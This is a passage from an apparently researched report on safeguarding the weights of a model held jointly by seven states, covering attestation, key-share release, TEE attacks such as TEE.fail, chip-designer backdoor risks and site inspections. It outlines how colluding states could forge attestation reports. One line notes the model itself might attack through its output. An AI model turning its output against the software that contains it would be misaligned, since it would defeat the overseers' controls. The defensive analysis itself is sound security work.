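| Boot loader | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Kernel | 17 | 04 | 18 | 05 |
| Model program | 58 | 86 | 58 | 93 |

Once the altered kernel is running, it can record false measurements for everything it loads, but it cannot undo the measurement the boot loader made of it before starting it. In the toy version, an attacker could work out that recording 51 for the model program brings the register back to 86, but nobody knows how to find such a number for a real hash function.

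The server also keeps a list of the individual measurements. F can repeat the calculation from the list, check that it gives the value in the register, and compare each entry with the manifest.

Nothing measures the code that runs first. That code is part of the root of trust, the hardware and keys that F must trust because no lower layer can check them.

A trusted execution environment reduces how much F has to check. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, explains that in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the launch measurement covers the initial memory of a protected virtual machine. The measurement can leave out the ordinary operating system around it, because the processor is supposed to stop that system from reading the protected memory.

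### One exchange between state F and a server

1. The server starts the protected virtual machine, and the hardware measures it.
2. The program inside generates a temporary pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
3. F's verifier sends the server a long random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements, F's random number and a hash of the temporary public key.
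5. F's verifier checks the signature. It follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the chip designer's root key and confirms that the designer has not revoked any of them.
6. The verifier checks that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurements match a current manifest in the transparency log.
7. F's key server confirms that F has approved the run, encrypts its share with the temporary public key and sends it.
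8. When the program has five shares, it rebuilds the decryption key and decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

The random number stops state A from replaying an old report. Without it, a technician could save an accurate report on Monday, install different software on Tuesday and then send Monday's report to F. A timestamp would be simpler, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own. Those environments would have to use an outside clock, which state A could set back.

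The temporary key prevents a more subtle attack. Suppose state A has an honest server and a second machine with no protection. F sends its random number to the unprotected machine, which passes it to the honest server and returns that server's genuine report. If F then sent its share unencrypted to the unprotected machine, state A could read it. F instead encrypts the share with the temporary key named in the report, so only the program on the honest server can decrypt it.

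F should also check that the report comes from one of the 1,250 processors that the states registered when they installed the machines. The chip designer's certificate shows only that a processor is genuine, and State A might own thousands of genuine processors of the same type in other buildings, where no other state can inspect them. Birkholz and colleagues similarly argue that an office network should admit the company's own laptops, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

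Once the attested program has the whole key, that program alone prevents someone from copying the model when the states agreed only to run it. The states must therefore review it as carefully as the software on their own key servers.

### An accepted report and a rejected one

Suppose F's verifier receives reports from two servers that should both be running version 4 of the control stack. The values are invented and shortened.

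| Check | Server 417 | Server 418 |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 9c2e…51, as sent | 77a0…1d, as sent |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Certificates | Lead to the designer's root key, none revoked | Lead to the designer's root key, none revoked |
| Processor | Registered | Registered |
| Debug mode | Off | Off |
| Final register value | e4d1…7a | 20bf…c3 |
| Value expected from the manifest | e4d1…7a | e4d1…7a |
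| Result | F encrypts its share and sends it | F sends nothing and records the refusal |

Server 418 sent a valid report, but the server's software does not match the manifest. The measurements match up to the kernel, then include a maintenance tool that the manifest does not list. A technician may have loaded the tool to repair a fault and forgotten to remove it. F can refuse without finding out why the tool is there, because losing one server out of 1,250 has little effect on the laboratory. State A can remove the tool, restart the server and ask again.

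Other failures suggest different causes. An old random number points to a replayed report, and an unregistered processor points to a machine outside the agreed site. An outdated firmware version could mean that state A missed an update or deliberately kept a version with a known security flaw.

### One shared verifier or seven national ones

With a shared verifier, a server only has to prove once what software it is running. The verifier signs the result, and the server shows it to all seven key servers. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because a traveller likewise shows one authority's document at many borders. Each state then needs to recognise only the verifier's signature and does not have to understand the report formats of several chip makers.

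But an intruder who controls the shared verifier can approve any software, and all seven key servers will then release their shares. The states could reduce this risk by having the verifier first attest its own software to them, an option that Birkholz and colleagues describe. Each state would then need a small verifier of its own to check that attestation.

With seven national verifiers, an intruder has to deceive at least five. The laboratory is also less likely to stop by accident. Suppose each verifier is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. A single shared verifier would then block new releases of the key for more than three and a half days a year. With seven, releases would stop only when at least three were down at once, which would happen for about 18 minutes a year.

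The extra computing is trivial. If every server restarts on the same day, the seven states together have to check 8,750 reports, and checking a signature takes a fraction of a second. Keeping the software, certificates and revocation lists up to date in seven capitals is harder.

Seven verifiers add less security if they all run the same program, just as seven rebuilds do if they share a compiler. The states could commission two or three verification programs from separate teams and divide them among the capitals. All seven verifiers would still depend on the chip designer's root key. A small state could let a partner run its verifier, but no partner should run enough verifiers to release five shares.

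Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation reports can help an attacker by showing which machines run weak firmware. State A might object to sharing its reports for this reason, but the laboratory's member states already know which versions the manifest allows, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold reports from them.

### When two programs must check each other

So far, only the key server has checked the model server. Sometimes each must check the other. For example, after a training run, the model program has to encrypt the new weights and send shares of the new key to the seven key servers. It should first make sure that those servers are genuine.

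Writing each program's expected hash into the other does not work, because changing a program changes its hash. Adding the model program's hash to the key-release program gives the key-release program a new hash. Adding that new hash to the model program changes the model program's hash, so the value stored in the key-release program is now wrong. Correcting that value changes the key-release program's hash again, and the cycle repeats.

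Imamura avoids the circular dependency by storing source code instead of hashes. Each program contains enough information to write out the exact source code of both. The key-release program writes out the model program's source, builds it reproducibly, measures the result and compares that measurement with the one in the model program's report. The model program checks the key-release program in the same way.

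Each program can produce its own complete source without storing a full copy, which would itself need to contain another copy, and so on. It does this by using one block of data twice. The block contains templates for both programs and a routine for assembling them. The routine fills in a template from the block and then inserts the block itself, which completes the text.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that such a program always exists. Suppose f is any computable behaviour that needs a program's source code as an input. Then there is a program e that behaves as f does when f receives e's own source. A later version of the theorem covers several programs at once. If K is the source of the key-release program and M the source of the model program, the task is to solve:

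```
behaviour of K = f(K, M)
behaviour of M = g(K, M)
```

A solution exists for every computable f and g, and a computer can construct it from them.

Imamura built two prototypes. In the first, two Python programs checked each other's signed measurements, but the signatures came from software that imitated a security chip. Each program also measured itself and wrote the result to a register it could reset. A valid signature therefore did not prove that the measured program was the one running. Imamura says a real deployment should leave measurement to a protected part of the system.

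The second prototype used two AWS Nitro Enclaves. Each rebuilt the other's image bit for bit and got the same measurements as the original build. Computing the expected measurements took about 6.9 seconds, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for only hashing the source. The enclaves did not go on to exchange or check signed reports. The prototypes therefore support Imamura's solution to the circular problem, but neither demonstrates the whole process on secure hardware.

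The method would be awkward for the laboratory. Every key server would have to rebuild the model program and its AI libraries, and hold all the tools needed to do so. Imamura suggests using attestable builds to do this work in advance, which could mean trusting another chip maker. With the current tools, changing one program also means rebuilding and reinstalling the whole group. A more selective method can leave programs that do not depend on the change as they are, but two programs that check each other always have to change together.

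The laboratory has a simpler solution because its expected measurements are already in the manifest. Imamura describes an AWS proposal for a notary that stores a measurement once K of N authorised signers have approved it, but objects that the notary is a trusted third party that could approve any code. In the laboratory, those signers would be the member states, which can already approve any code by signing a manifest, so they would not have to trust anyone new.

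The manifest must stay outside the measured programs, or the circular dependency returns. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each have a field that can hold the manifest's hash. The host fills in this field at launch, and the hardware includes it in the signed report without changing the measurement of the code. State A could enter the hash of a false manifest, but F would see that hash in the report and withhold its share.

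### What a start-up measurement misses

Suppose all 1,250 servers pass every check on Monday morning. An intruder breaks into one on Tuesday through a bug in the model program and changes the program in memory. On Wednesday, F sends a new random number and receives a valid report with the right measurements, because the register still holds the values recorded at Monday's start-up. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in a report may be much older than its signature.

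The measurement covers the program but not the requests and files it reads later, so an intruder might need only one malformed request or file to exploit a bug. The attack could also come from the model itself, through output that other software processes.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out that if an approved program has a function for exporting the weights, attestation does not remove it. Anyone able to call the function could take the model without breaking in, and every attestation report would still pass.

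Attestation also cannot detect changes to an unmeasured component, such as a policy file left out of the register. The states should compare the list of measurements with their inventory of the control stack and decide what to do about each gap. For example, they could measure the component, block its access to the protected memory, or accept having to trust it.

### Checking again while the model runs

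A second report helps only if something has taken new measurements since the first. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* proposes extending attestation to the integrity and behaviour of running software. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, developed it with Fr0ntierX and Invary, two companies that sell related products. It is still a draft (version 0.9.6), and the group took comments until 31 August 2026.

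A running program is harder to check than a file because its memory changes constantly. A monitor can hash the parts that should stay constant, such as the kernel's instructions, but an intruder may change only the data, which those hashes would miss. The monitor also has to run somewhere the intruder cannot reach, or the intruder can make it report that nothing is wrong.

Repeated checks also leave gaps. A one-terabyte model file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so with hourly checks an intruder could break in, copy the model and restore the original program before the next check. The states would do better to combine the checks with limits on how fast data can leave the building.

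Repeated checks are more useful for withdrawing permission. The key servers could require each model server to renew its authorisation every hour, and the program could stop and erase its key if a renewal fails. If two servers turn out to have a dangerous fault, the states can let their authorisation lapse. However, an intruder who controls the program can keep it running and prevent it from erasing the key, and no renewal scheme can recover a key that has already leaked.

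### Combining reports from processors and AI chips

The verifier needs reports from the AI chips as well as the main processor, because the decrypted weights are in the AI chips' memory most of the time. Those chips have their own firmware and sign their own reports. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several such parts a composite device, which a verifier should trust only after checking every part. One part collects evidence from the others, adds a description of how they fit together and sends it all to the verifier.

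If each server has eight AI chips, F must check nine reports per server, or 11,250 in all. It must also check that all nine reports come from the same server. Otherwise, state A could send F reports from eight unaltered chips in another room while the weights go to eight altered ones. Putting F's random number in all nine reports does not prevent this, because A can pass the number to the other room. The protected program on the main processor should therefore check the chips itself, open an encrypted connection to each one, and send weights only over those connections.

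Companies already sell combinations of this kind. In March, Corvex (2026) announced a product that uses Intel's TDX on the main processor and NVIDIA's protected mode on the AI chips, and releases the model's key only after attestation. Corvex says the weights are unencrypted only inside the AI chips' protected memory, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. If the two kinds of chip come from different makers, F has to trust both makers, because a flaw in either kind of chip could expose the weights.

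### TRACE and the Weight Custody Manifest

Two proposals from 2026 would give parts of this process a common format. OPAQUE, which sells software for protected AI, started both, and its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, leads them.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for recording what an AI system ran. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governing the specification, which OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on a site for Python software, shows a sample record containing hashes of the model's weights and the policy, the software's measurement, details of the build, the verifier's verdict and a link to a transparency log. State F could use such a record to follow a run back to the agreed source without collecting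 evidence from five places.

That page describes TRACE as a developer preview of a draft and says later versions may not be compatible. OPAQUE (2026) reports 135,000 downloads of its code library in ten weeks, but this figure is not a count of the organisations using it. AMD and Intel also have an interest in TRACE's success, because they make the chips that sign the evidence. TII (2026), the institute in Abu Dhabi, says it will provide the reference environment for "sovereign AI deployment". Such deployment is close to the laboratory's situation, but neither announcement describes several states controlling one model.

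The Weight Custody Manifest covers the release of the key. The model's builder and a custodian sign a document that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the software allowed to unlock them. A key server then follows much the same steps as F's, using a single-use random number and a temporary key tied to the report. The laboratory would have to adapt the design by replacing the two signers with its member states and splitting the key into shares.

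In a small demonstration in Siddique's article for the Agentic AI Foundation, the key server released a key for the approved measurement and withheld the key when he changed the measurement. The evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder, so the test showed only that the program applied its rule correctly. The specification has not reached version 1.0, and the article describes its test suite as a self-test, "not independent certification".

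Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that all 91 tests in the public suite pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of AI chips. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers. Help Net Security notes that better software cannot prevent forgery by someone who has extracted a chip's signing key, because the forged report has a valid signature and F's verifier will accept it.

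## When one member designed the chip and another houses it

State F's verifier accepts any report with a valid signature, so its reliability depends on who can produce one. States A and B are both well placed to try, because state A houses the processors and state B's chip designer certified their keys. No joint laboratory has yet had to choose hardware under these conditions, so the evidence comes from commercial chips, a diplomatic dispute and design proposals.

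### What the chip designer controls

Intel's documentation shows how much attestation depends on the chip's designer. A verifier checks each report against certificates that trace back to Intel's certificate authority. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, this guarantees that a genuine Intel processor produced the report. For servers with several processors, Intel's registration service also stores the machine's root keys and later uses them to derive the public keys it certifies.

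The designer also signs the processor's low-level code and decides when a version is out of date. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, verifiers that ask for "early" reference data get the update as soon as Intel discloses a flaw, while those that ask for the standard data, or don't specify, get it twelve months later. For flaws disclosed on 10 February 2026, the standard data change on 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier with the default setting could accept a server with a known flaw as up to date, so F should choose the early data.

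Revocation gives state B a way to stop the laboratory. If the designer revoked the certificates of all 1,250 processors, every verifier that followed its revocation list would refuse to release a share. F could ignore the list, because whoever runs a verifier decides what it checks, but it might then accept a stolen key. The states should agree in advance on who can overrule a mass revocation and what evidence that requires.

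### How B could vouch for a false machine

Suppose A and B want to copy the model, and the other states have approved an ordinary run on server 417.

1. The designer creates a signing key on an ordinary computer and issues a certificate that assigns the key to server 417's processor.
2. State A connects that computer to its network in place of server 417.
3. The computer copies the expected measurements from the manifest, adds F's random number and a temporary public key, and signs the result.
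4. F's verifier finds a valid certificate, a registered processor and the right measurements, so F's key server sends its share.

A and B already have two shares, so they need only three more to decrypt the model. Neither could easily do this alone, because B would need access to A's network and A would need a signing key.

The states can make the trick harder by recording each processor's public key at installation and rejecting any other key for that processor. Intel issues new certificates after security updates, so the states might have to record keys several times. Recording them also wouldn't help if the designer had kept a copy of the original private key.

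*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain such key material and that a government could compel them to hand it over, though the engineer calls this speculative. The review cites more than 11,000 US national security letters in 2023 as evidence of secret compulsion. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to reveal the demand. Demanding signing keys would go much further than demanding records, but F cannot check from outside whether state B has done so.

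### The October 2025 findings

State A may not need the designer's help. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. According to CyberInsider, it extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments and undermined their attestation. NVIDIA's AI chips rely on those environments for their own attestation, so the researchers could break that too. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek.

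The attacker needs physical access to the server. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of its operating system. State A owns the building and administers the machines, so it could have both. According to the Ritual engineer's review, the researchers forged an Intel report that contained nonsensical measurements but still passed verification at the highest level of trust.

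Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports that AMD also considers them out of scope and said it had no plans for a fix. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

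Schneier objects that physical access is the threat these environments are meant to withstand. The vendors' position is more defensible for ordinary cloud customers, because companies such as Google protect their data centres with armed guards and biometric locks. In the invented laboratory, the guards work for state A, so F would be relying on the state it most suspects for the protection that the chip lacks.

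### What the vendors have changed since

Intel has not extended its guarantee to these attacks, and microcode cannot repair the weakness in existing processors, according to the Ritual engineer's review. Intel has instead worked on a way to show who has the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The first version of Intel's tool for this can extract machines' identities, according to Benny_Intel, a moderator on the company's forum.

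Such statements would help a cloud customer, who may currently be unable to tell whether a report came from Google's guarded data centre or somebody's garage. For F, a statement that state A owns server 417 only confirms its worry. The states could have a joint inspection team sign the statements instead, but F would then be relying on the team's presence at the site.

The review found no equivalent announcement for AMD. But AMD sometimes releases fixes for physical attacks that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a different flaw that also requires physical access to exploit. The company released fixes for it between November 2025 and April 2026 as an extra precaution. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update.

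Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports another attack on AMD's processors, in which a malicious host could read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports without physical access. Guards would not have stopped this attack, so F should not assume that a locked server room makes up for every weakness in the chip.

### China, NVIDIA and the H20

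A government can reject a foreign chip even if no one has shown that it contains a backdoor. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The Trump administration had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier.

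The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting material. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that nobody should build such controls, because hackers could exploit them and customers would lose confidence in American technology.

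China's suspicion had some basis in American policy debates. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. The following week, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed discussions about changing chips' software or hardware to track their location better, though he said he had not personally discussed it with NVIDIA or AMD (Lee, Amin and Lun, *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says*). These reports show official interest in tracking, but they don't show that the H20 had a hidden tracker or an off switch.

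NVIDIA could not settle the matter by denying it, and state B's designer would have the same problem. Even if F's engineers were satisfied, its ministers might refuse to depend on the chip.

The dispute is also awkward for the laboratory because its hardware is supposed to work only with permission. NVIDIA's objection to hidden controls and single points of failure is weaker when all seven states know about the control and five must agree to use it, but a flaw could still let one state use it alone.

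### Reviewing an existing chip

The quickest response is to choose a chip already on sale and examine it thoroughly. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard of this kind. Firmware and a chip's logical design are relatively easy to check after the chip has been developed. Google's review of Intel's TDX identified five vulnerabilities and listed 35 other weaknesses, bugs and suggestions, according to Valamehr (2026) in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*.

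But reviewers cannot add protection that the designer never intended. Even if Google had found every bug in the TDX code, the October 2025 attack would have worked. Aarne and Petrie complain more generally that companies rush commercial chips to market and that customers are poorly equipped to assess them. The security functions may also be so entangled with the rest of the processor that another manufacturer could not easily copy them.

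A review is therefore a reasonable way to guard against outside intruders and accidental flaws. It protects much less against state A, and it cannot rule out that state B's designer kept a copy of the keys.

### Designing one jointly

The seven states could instead write the requirements themselves and make them cover an attacker who owns the building. Aarne and Petrie think this may be most necessary for the tamper-proof enclosure, because physical protection is a less established science than cryptography and harder to verify mathematically.

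The main drawback is the delay. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates very roughly that adding a guarantee processor to all leading AI chips could take one to four years from when the manufacturer begins work. Chips with the processor might displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work begins. The laboratory needs only 1,250 servers, so it would not have to wait for the whole industry to change. But the seven governments would have to agree on what to build before the manufacturer could begin.

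The states could save time by attaching a separately made security component to existing AI chips. State A could disconnect this component more easily than one inside the chip, so the enclosure would have to protect the connection as well.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are two possible starting points. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched, includes a design for a complete, separate security chip that can be mounted on a circuit board. Caliptra, developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a block that a designer builds into a larger processor to measure the first software it runs. The states could order OpenTitan chips from a manufacturer they all accept, but they would have to protect the wiring between those chips and the main processor. Caliptra avoids much of that wiring, but the larger processor around it may still have a secret design and come from state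 B. Neither project by itself secures the AI chip's memory, which holds the decrypted weights.

### Why an open design does not prove what is in the chip

F can check open-source software by compiling it and comparing hashes, but it cannot check a modern processor this way, because it cannot manufacture a second copy in its capital and a finished chip has no hash to compare with the design.

Software turns the published design files into a physical layout, a factory makes the chip, and another company may package it. Someone could introduce a change at any of these steps. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites researchers who showed how to hide a malicious change without adding circuits or altering the layout. Such a change would be nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

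Somebody also has to give each chip a signing key and certify that key. An open design shows how the chip should protect the key, but not whether anyone at the factory copied it. F would want observers at that stage, or a process in which several states jointly certify the key.

The Ritual engineer's review describes one effort to make chips easier to check, the Trustless TEE Initiative. It is working on open hardware, non-destructive inspection, and signing keys that the chip regenerates from tiny physical differences instead of storing. The work on signing keys alone is a four-year programme, and the complete hardware is not close to production.

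An open design is still useful because reviewers can find mistakes and back doors in the design itself, and two rival factories can make chips to the same specification.

### Pairing processors from rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie suggest using two such chips together. Suppose B's bloc makes guarantee processor X and a rival bloc makes Y. Both chips check every request, and the device acts only if their results match. If a request has four approvals and a sabotaged X outputs "release", an uncompromised Y outputs "refuse" and the device locks. F does not need to know which bloc is honest, as long as the blocs do not collude.

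Everyone must trust the device that compares the answers. If B's bloc makes it, the bloc could design it to use only X's answer. Everyone must also trust the enclosure, because a technician who can connect X directly to the lock can bypass even a sound comparison device. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

The comparison device may be simple enough for both states to trust, because it only compares two answers. Cankaya reports that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips. The comparison gets more complicated when the answers include digital signatures, because two honest processors may sign the same answer differently. Aarne and Petrie leave these details for others to work out.

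A second processor also makes it harder to force a wrong decision, but not necessarily to steal a secret. If X and Y both have the decryption key, a leak from either exposes the secret. Similarly, the laboratory would do little to keep its model secret by buying half its servers from a second designer, because the model would be on both kinds of machine and an attacker could choose the weaker one.

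Aarne and Petrie illustrate the cost with a hypothetical example in which security measures rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. If the laboratory's AI chips cost $400 million, security would cost $40 million instead of $20 million. The design would also have a political drawback, since either bloc could stop the laboratory by making its processor's output differ from the other's.

A cheaper variation may suit the laboratory's single site. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design the enclosure for chips that the other bloc uses. Here, states that distrust A could design the enclosure for A's servers, since they would have good reason to make it strong.

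### Doing without a mutually trusted chip

Cankaya thinks rival states should stop trying to build a complex processor that both can trust. He proposes monitoring what goes in and out of ordinary AI servers and checking some of the work afterwards:

1. Devices on the network cables record hashes of the traffic. The host keeps the data.
2. The other states choose some of those hashes at random.
3. The host supplies the matching data to an isolated room inside its own facility.
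4. Each side's computer repeats the calculations and checks whether they explain the traffic and follow the rules.
5. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

Each side relies on its own computer. Both sides need to inspect only simple components without programmable logic, such as glass fibres that split a light signal and links that carry data one way, and the enclosures around them. The host can also check all outgoing data against its own calculation, so that the monitoring equipment can't be used to steal the model. Guards and inspectors still have to ensure that nobody bypasses the cables.

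This could work with existing AI chips. In a working draft, Cankaya sets targets of deploying the system within weeks or months for less than 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the complete system.

The checks happen after a job has run, which is a serious drawback for a jointly held model. Suppose the other states recheck 1% of jobs at random. They would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 unapproved jobs run by state A, but only a 1% chance of catching a single unapproved job. Repeated misuse would be risky for A, but it might accept the risk of a single job that let it copy the weights, since the others could not take the copy back even if they caught it.

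Cankaya designed the system to let states check how a rival uses its own machines. The laboratory would still need key shares and attestation to control access to the model. Monitoring would also give F evidence that does not depend on the chip designer's signature.

### Choosing an option

No project has tested these combinations, so the table is a judgement about which would suit the invented laboratory. "Several years" assumes that development succeeds.

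| Whom F distrusts | Needed within a year | Can wait several years |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruders | An existing chip after a joint review | A reviewed chip with an open security component |
| Host state A | A reviewed chip, with guards from other states at the site | A tamper-proof enclosure designed by states other than A |
| State B and its designer | A reviewed chip with keys recorded at installation, plus network monitoring if it is ready | Paired processors, one from outside B's bloc |
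| A and B together | Keep the weights out of A's building, because monitoring might only reveal a theft afterwards | Paired processors and a jointly trusted enclosure, plus network monitoring |

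## Joint inspections of machines and sites

Recording processor keys at installation, posting guards and fitting enclosures all require state A to let people from other states into its building. Once inside, these people can establish three things that no remote check can.

A joint inspection can confirm that the machine sending the reports is the one in the room. Attestation shows that a registered processor signed a report, but not where the processor is. To check, an inspector can unplug every cable from the server except the power lead, connect a laptop and send a random number for the processor to sign. With the other cables unplugged, the server can't use them to relay the number to a processor in another building. A hidden radio could still relay it, so the inspector also has to shield the server from radio signals.

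Inspectors can also see whether anyone has opened the server's enclosure. This matters because the attack researchers published in October 2025 needed physical access to the machine.

Inspectors will find it hardest to establish that no unlisted machine holds the model or its key. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that proving something exists is much easier than proving it doesn't. They still think a host has ample means to show that a data centre contains only the listed hardware. Inspectors can compare the building with its plans, trace the connections, and monitor every door and loading bay. But equipment keeps shrinking, which makes it easier to hide. Inspectors may be able to rule out an unlisted server in the hall, but they can't rule out that someone is carrying a copy of the weights, because a memory card that holds a terabyte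 is the size of a fingernail.

### From the factory to the shredder

Inspectors need records to compare the machines with. Arms-control specialists call the underlying idea chain of custody, which the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* (2010) describes as techniques that give confidence that what comes out of a process is what went in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking random samples of a country's AI chips from manufacture to destruction. The laboratory has only 1,250 servers at one address, so it could track them all.

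| Stage | What the states do | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Observers watch the final assembly and the creation of each processor's signing key | A production list signed by the factory and the observers |
| Registration | Inspectors note each processor's public key and serial number | An entry in a shared register |
| Transport | One team seals the crates and another checks the seals on arrival | Photographs and times from both ends |
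| Installation | Inspectors test every server and seal its enclosure | A floor plan, a first attestation report and a photograph of each seal |
| Maintenance | Inspectors from two states watch the repair and reseal the server | A repair log listing the old seal, the new seal and the parts exchanged |
| Random examination | Inspectors compare randomly chosen servers with the register | A dated result for each server |
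| Retirement | Inspectors identify the server and watch a shredder destroy its processors and storage | A destruction certificate and a closed register entry |

Joint inspection is weakest at the manufacturing stage. Harack and colleagues expect chip makers and their governments to resist observers, because watching production would reveal trade secrets. They also know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip. The states could buy spare processors and destroy a few at random to inspect them. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. But nobody can prove that two chips are identical, so finding no tampering in the samples would not show that the other chips are unaltered. Random testing would deter state B's designer from altering a whole batch, but it would probably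 miss a single altered chip.

Seals can be cheap. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter, which dries in a random pattern. An inspector spreads it over a joint in the server's enclosure and photographs the dried pattern. Opening the enclosure disturbs the thousands of flecks, and recreating their arrangement is very difficult. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the server but not what they did, and inspectors don't discover it until their next visit. Cameras, acoustic detectors and motion sensors can monitor the server between visits without observing its computations.

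Repairs make the seals less useful. AI chips often fail, and if the laboratory has 10,000 of them and 5% fail each year, technicians will have a legitimate reason to break nearly ten seals a week. The states could station inspectors at the site permanently. It would be cheaper for state A to move each faulty server to a jointly sealed cage and repair it during the inspectors' monthly visit. On average, about 21 servers would be waiting for repair, or less than 2% of all servers.

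### Equipment that both sides can trust

State A will wonder whether the inspectors' instruments record more than they should. Nuclear arms control has dealt with this problem for decades. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) divides it into authentication, in which the inspecting side satisfies itself that the equipment's readings are accurate, and certification, in which the host satisfies itself that the equipment doesn't leak secrets.

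Either task is fairly easy alone. The trouble is that both sides want to be the last to examine the device in private. If F's engineers have it last, state A may suspect a hidden transmitter. If A's engineers have it last, F may suspect that it now reports "intact" for every seal. MacArthur and colleagues propose this way out:

1. The two sides design the device together, and neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand.
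2. The host examines several identical copies and approves them.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the visit and at least one more to take home.
4. They take the second copy apart at home and compare it with the design.
5. Both sides test the first copy together, then use it. The remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares.

The host examines every copy of a device, and the inspectors then choose which one to use. Suppose the host, state A, has approved ten seal readers, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and two others to dismantle. If A rigs all ten, the inspectors will find out when they dismantle the two. A's best plan is to rig three. There is then a 17.5% chance that the inspectors use a rigged reader and dismantle two unmodified ones, but a 53% chance that they dismantle at least one rigged reader and discover the tampering.

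That calculation assumes that dismantling a reader always reveals the change, which is realistic only for simple electronics. Both sides also have to guard the chosen reader until they use it. MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood" and that the process can be cumbersome and expensive. They also rely partly on reciprocity, since a host that abuses its position will soon be the inspector and could be treated the same way. In the laboratory, only state A hosts the 1,250 servers. It would have more to lose by obstructing inspections if each capital had its own key server and A could inspect those.

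The states should start developing inspection methods early. Harack and colleagues credit the success of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty partly to equipment that let the United States check missiles leaving a Soviet facility. Engineers had begun work on such methods years before the signing.

### What Britain and Norway found

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began studying how a state without such weapons could check that another was dismantling them. They swapped roles for the first exercises, which took place in Norway in 2008 and 2009. Norway played Torland, a fictional state with nuclear weapons, and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania, a fictional state without them. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead.

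Norway and the United Kingdom also built an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only a pass or a fail. According to their report *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), it checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold without revealing the ratio. The team built it from commercial components, tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and then modified it to improve its accuracy. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the team was still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

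The exercise of December 2010 went less smoothly. This time Britain hosted, at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site, and Norway inspected. The organisers had told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. The hosts withheld the building plans and described the building in ambiguous language, so the inspectors misunderstood what it was for. They could not identify possible routes for diverting material. The hosts also would not discuss how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would work on it. Fire and explosives rules cut the inspectors' time inside and made it harder to talk to one another, and they left with an incomplete picture of the site.

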